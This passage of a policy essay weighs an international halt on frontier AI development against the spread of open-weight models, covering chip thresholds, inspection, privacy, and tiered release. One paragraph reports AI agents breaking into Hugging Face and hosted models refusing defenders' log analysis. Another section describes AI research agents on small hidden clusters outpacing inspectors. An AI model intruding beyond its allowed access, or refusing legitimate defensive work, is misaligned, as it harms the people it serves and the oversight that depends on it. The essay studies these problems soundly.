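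Taiwan would have to take part too, though most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear inspections there. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it allows inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The history of nuclear weapons is less encouraging than that arrangement. The team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how the world deals with countries that break such rules, but North Korea got its weapons anyway. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without signing the treaty. The world has lived with a few extra nuclear powers, but by the team's own account it might not survive one extra country with superintelligence. The coalition would have to be much more successful than the treaty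 it takes as a model. It would have one advantage, because advanced AI chips are harder to make domestically than a first atomic bomb has proved to be.

### The cost to privacy and ordinary computing

With a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, the rules would affect very few private individuals but would reach well beyond AI companies. The draft defines a cluster by its computing power, not its use, so its examples include "every supercomputer" and three eight-chip servers in the same building. Many university departments would have to move their machines. Military and intelligence agencies would have to accept some form of checking even at data centres unrelated to AI, although the draft would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

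Inspectors might also see private information, because the training data they check before approving a run could include medical records, bank data or trade secrets. The draft would have them record what they looked at and leave all storage devices behind. Other sensitive inspections have similar protections, but hospital patients might still object to American and Chinese officials reading their records.

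To reach smaller owners, Scher and colleagues suggest updating chips' built-in software to report their location, and bundling the change with essential security updates to encourage people to install it. Anyone who refused the tracking would have to use a less secure machine. That seems a bad trade-off when AI is helping criminals find more software flaws, especially since Scher and colleagues say the tracking would not stop a determined government.

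They accept that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that superintelligence would put far more power in the hands of a few people, and that shared international control, narrow legal authority and openness could limit the abuse. This comparison supports their plan over an unrestricted race, but it does not show that a halt needs every one of these powers. Some of them, such as location tracking for small owners, may add too little safety to justify the intrusion.

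Enforcement would burden more people if better training methods forced governments to lower the 16-chip line. If training efficiency tripled each year, the line would fall to about five H100-equivalents after one year, below one after three, and to 0.2 after four, roughly the power of today's best gaming card. At Patel and Han's slower rate, reaching that level would take nearly ten years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers at all, and say it is "certainly not morally desirable" to try. They would restrict research instead, which would spare owners of gaming computers but put more of the burden on AI researchers.

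## Which future release would put a halt out of reach

With today's released models, a halt mainly has to control training, but a more dangerous release could change that. Scher and colleagues say that once someone has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone, governments have to control inference as well as training. They say the same of a model that could do much of the work of AI development, because it could find more efficient training methods that make up for limits on hardware. Their draft agreement concentrates on training and assumes that the halt begins before anyone has built such a model.

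The condition also covers closed models. But if one company holds the only copy of a model's weights, a government can control inference by controlling that company's servers. Once the weights are published, it would have to control everyone with hardware that can run the model.

### What controlling inference would involve

Companies that host models can already check who their customers are, keep records, limit each customer's use and close accounts. Governments could make all of this compulsory at monitored data centres and have inspectors confirm that operators ran only permitted weights. For machines elsewhere, governments would have to ban hardware capable of running the dangerous model, or require chips that block it. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant chip controls, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections, but none are ready.

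Controls on inference intrude further than limits on training. Inspectors can approve a training run by examining one project's code and data, but to control inference they would have to know what people ask a model and what it answers, since a harmful request can use the same weights and chips as a harmless one. Slow connections between groups of chips can keep a monitored site from doing large training runs, but they would still allow inference. Software would have to do most of the screening, and it would make mistakes.

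*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes how Hugging Face's staff investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents. They first tried to use commercial hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers, but the models refused, apparently because the real attack commands in the records triggered their safeguards. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Strict controls on inference would remove that fallback unless governments made exceptions for people responding to an attack.

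Small clusters would be the hardest to control. The draft lets anyone keep 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, enough to run many capable models. The largest models are harder to run on so few chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to serve Kimi K3 with good performance. But the draft's limit counts computing power, not memory. Nvidia's H200 has about the same computing power as an H100 but 141 GB of memory, so sixteen of them could hold Kimi K3 at 4 bits per weight with more than 800 GB to spare. A halt that had to control inference would need either a limit on memory as well or a much lower limit on chips.

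### A slightly better model

Suppose a company publishes a model a few months more advanced than Kimi K3.1 Pro that still cannot cause a catastrophe. A halt would still only have to stop large training runs and large improvements to released models. Neither would become harder to detect, but anyone who broke the rules would start from a better model.

Let *B* be the ability of the best released model, *G* the most that people could add to it during the halt without being stopped, and *T* the level at which inference alone could cause a catastrophe. The halt works as long as

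*B* + *G* < *T*

Each better release raises *B* and uses up some of the margin. On Epoch AI's index, the four-month lag of open models corresponded to 8 points, or about 2 points a month. If *T* were 30 points above today's best released model and *G* were 10, releases could continue at that pace for ten months before the margin ran out. These values for *T* and *G* are invented, and a general index is a poor measure of danger. But *G* grows as training methods improve, so a twenty-year halt needs a larger starting margin than a two-year halt.

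One such release would probably not decide whether a halt could work, but a dozen together might, without any of them looking decisive at the time. Scher and colleagues make the related argument that governments that wait for a clear sign of danger may halt development too late.

### Mass harm on eight chips

Suppose a published model lets a small group kill a great many people, for example with a biological weapon, and runs on eight H100s, half the number the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored. The world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents would make almost two million sets of eight. Even if governments monitored 99% of them, nearly 20,000 sets would remain unmonitored. Inspectors could never establish that nobody was running the model.

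Governments could still reduce the number of users by removing the model from hosting sites, keeping it off rented servers and punishing possession. Suppose 1,000 groups had the wish and the means to use it, and each had a 0.1% chance of success in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

If controls stopped 900 of the groups, the chance would fall to about 10% a year, but would still reach 63% over ten years. The controls would give governments time, and their value would depend on how governments used it. Governments could make the other steps harder, for instance by having companies that sell genetic material check their customers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough, because they think some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and practically impossible to defend against.

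If a released model could help people make a weapon, a halt would come too late to prevent that danger. It could still prevent superintelligence, because such a model may be no better than today's at designing its successor. Governments would need both the halt and controls on inference, and the controls would be far more intrusive and far less reliable than the halt.

### A model that replaces a laboratory's staff

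A released model that did AI research as well as the staff of a leading laboratory would threaten a halt more directly. The draft's research rules depend on inspectors knowing who the important researchers are, and nobody could track copies of a model in the same way.

The table shows how many chips such a workforce would need if one agent did the work of one researcher. The figures are based on the earlier example of a trillion-weight model, with 28 agents on each eight-chip server.

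| AI researchers | Roughly equal to | H100 chips | Registration under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | A small company's research team | 16 | Not required |
| 300 | The critical staff of the leading companies | 88 | Between day 100 and year 2 |
| 5,000 | All the leading companies' technical staff | 1,432 | Within ten days |

A workforce of a few hundred would fit on a cluster that inspectors might not find for a year or more. Its experiments would need more chips, which could slow it down a great deal, because a hidden team could not test ideas that help only at large scale.

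If experiments did not hold the AI researchers back, they could make a limit on training useless much sooner. The earlier example was a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. After a little over nine years of threefold annual progress, sixteen chips could train it in four weeks. If AI researchers made that progress three times as fast, it would take about three years. Governments might see no sign of the progress until someone used the new methods.

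To prevent this, a halt would have to stop people from using the model for AI research. Inspectors could order operators at monitored sites to block such work, though much of it looks like ordinary programming, and they would have little chance of stopping it elsewhere. The remaining option would be to have far fewer chips in the world, either by ending production, as Harpaz proposes, or by decommissioning existing chips, which Scher and colleagues considered and rejected for their own plan. A halt would still be possible in principle, but the world would lose much of its ordinary use of AI.

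Each release of a better open-weight model makes a halt a little harder, and a few releases make it much harder, but there is no single point of no return. The closest would be the release of a model that can do a laboratory's research on a small number of chips. As far as public evidence shows, nobody has released one. The claim that it is already too late for a halt may become true after a future release, which is a reason to start a halt earlier.

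### Whether companies will keep publishing

Some developers have become more cautious about releasing their best models. IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* describes American support for openness as shrinking under commercial and national security pressure, citing Meta. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by consensusdrift, quotes a judgement that a Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". But American companies still release some open models. Meta has published Muse Spark Open, and Amazon released Ergo in December.

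China matters more, because its companies publish the strongest models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed and that Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who wanted full release and managers who cared more about revenue from hosted access. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that Alibaba kept the best version of Qwen 3.6 closed, then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host it.

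Alibaba has a large cloud business and can profit from keeping customers on its own servers. Smaller Chinese companies have stronger reasons to publish their model weights, because they lack the chips to serve everyone and an open release brings them attention, investors and staff. A product director at Zhipu told an interviewer that Americans would not accept access hosted by a Chinese company, so Zhipu had to release its models openly to enter that market.

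The Chinese government has sent mixed signals. In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). That month, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, but also for "security and controllability". On 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

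AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would leave most AI technology freely exportable, simplify licensing for open-source exports, and exempt technology already in the public domain. The controls would also exempt foreigners' use of a model through a website or app, whereas the American order against Fable restricted access to a hosted model. The Chinese draft could give companies there a reason to keep their best models on their own servers, where they could sell foreigners access without a licence.

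Observers disagree about what will follow. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, says China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. The think tank CNAS, introducing its article *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, called the draft a sign of a potential shift in Chinese policy. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column in The Straits Times, argues that the draft shows Beijing can stop the releases, although it is not doing so now.

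Webster expects Beijing to step in only when it sees security risks it cannot reduce by other means and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He doubts fear of dissidents will be the trigger, since officials already monitor the Chinese internet closely. He thinks a serious cyberattack or a laboratory demonstration of a biological weapon is more likely. Chinese officials may also feel they have time, because American companies will probably encounter any new danger first.

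Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights nineteen days after the draft appeared, which supports Webster's view for now. Commey notes that the American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, and Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that impede them the greatest potential threat to that leadership. Releases will probably continue in the near term, but neither China nor the United States has a settled policy that its government would have to overturn to keep the next dangerous model private.

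### Release by tiers

Several proposals would allow most releases and hold back only the most dangerous. Özcan and colleagues would leave existing models available and make openness depend on demonstrated safety. If a model passed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download it, much as approved scientists get medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could use the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they never receive the weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release.

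*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes tiers for learning, exploration and frontier AI. An independent body would judge each system by its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. The strictest judgement would decide the tier. A tutoring program that could act alone for long periods would therefore not get open release just because it was for schools. The public could not download the weights of systems in the frontier tier.

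Chinese scholars have made similar proposals. Cheung and Wang report that Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed three tiers of rules. Basic open models would only have to be registered, frontier ones would face security reviews and export controls, and technology that bears on national security would be published little or not at all. Huang Li would ban publication of any model whose weights could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the ban on models that could help find flaws would already cover GLM-5.3. None of these proposals is law, but by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the tiers to the public.

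Tiers would suit a halt well because they would stop *B* from rising towards *T* while leaving less capable models unrestricted. Approved downloads are their weakest part, as the leak of the first LLaMA model showed. A single dishonest or careless recipient could leak the weights, so a sandbox is much safer for a model that would meet the inference condition.

Tiers also need wide agreement. Özcan and colleagues point out that in 2025 Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might pose a high risk of helping people make weapons. In the same period, DeepSeek's updated R1, whose weights anyone could download, scored higher on general benchmarks. A general score does not show that R1 was equally dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking whether it was.

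### Whom withholding delays

One argument for publishing even fairly dangerous models is that withholding them may delay defenders rather than attackers. A foreign intelligence agency or a rich criminal group can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a competitor's release, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software often can't. Commey turns this argument into a mathematical model.

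While a developer withholds a model, each group obtains an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the model is worth *q* to a group, releasing it immediately raises the group's expected capability after *t* years by

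*q* × *e*^(−λ*t*)

After one year, the gain from release is 0.39*q* for the attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, the defenders gain more because more of them would still have been waiting for one. The main reason to withhold a model is opportunistic criminals, who gain nearly the whole of *q* because they have few other ways to get one.

Commey then compares four policies by their total benefits minus harms, first with the starting values and then with 2,048 other combinations.

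| Policy | Score with the starting values | Share of the 2,048 cases in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then open release with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
| Immediate open release with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Hosted or gated access only | −1.46 | 18% |
| Immediate open release with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

In Commey's model, even removable safeguards help because they deter some casual criminals. Commey chose the model's values to illustrate the arguments, so its shares of cases are not probabilities. The shares also depend heavily on the range of values considered. Hosted or gated access was best in 8% of cases with a narrow range and 32% with a wide one.

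The model is more useful for judging how long early access should last. Defenders gain a head start only if they have protected their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If they finish at a rate μ per year and have early access for τ years, the chance of this is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ + λ)τ))

With Commey's values of 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for the attackers' λ, the chance is 70% with a year of early access. It is about 9% with two weeks, the time Zhipu gave its security partners with GLM-5.3. The values are only illustrative, but they suggest that early access should last until defenders have installed their fixes, as Commey also advises.

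This analysis settles little about a model that could cause mass harm, because the user has to estimate how much harm a catastrophe would do. If that estimate is high enough, withholding the model is best however quickly attackers find substitutes. Commey also assumes that other companies keep building comparable models, and a halt would remove many of those substitutes. If a halt cut the rate at which attackers find substitutes from 0.95 to 0.2 a year, their average wait would rise from about one year to five, so withholding would work much better than it does now.

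### Other reasons to publish

Open weights have benefits beyond defence. Toh and Jain, who oppose publishing frontier models, list private use, independent auditing, reproducible research and adaptation to neglected languages as benefits. consensusdrift counts six national or regional AI projects built at least partly on Mistral's models, including ones in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland. In a letter published by Microsoft (2026), supporters argue that open weights widen access, encourage competition and give users more control. Microsoft sells the computing that many customers use to run such models.

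Commey observes that withholding a model and offering only hosted access protects a company's subscription income, whether or not it makes anyone safer. A company may also release models too readily when the harm from misuse falls on other people. These are good reasons not to let companies decide alone which models are too dangerous, and not to ban all new releases. They are weaker reasons against holding back the few models that might meet the inference condition. A Danish language project doesn't need the most capable model in the world, and auditors can examine a frontier model in a sandbox.

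Open models close to the frontier might also give the public an early warning. Özcan and colleagues mention that some developers believe public scrutiny finds more safety problems than internal testing. If the first serious incident with an open model were frightening but limited, it might increase support for a halt more than years of argument about private models that few people have seen.

This argument works only if the warning comes before a release that can cause a catastrophe, and the model that served as the warning would stay in circulation afterwards. There are safer ways to get the same information. Companies could publish the results of dangerous-capability tests, and outside evaluators could work inside the companies, as Amodei proposes. A controlled demonstration could show officials what a model can do without giving anyone else its weights.
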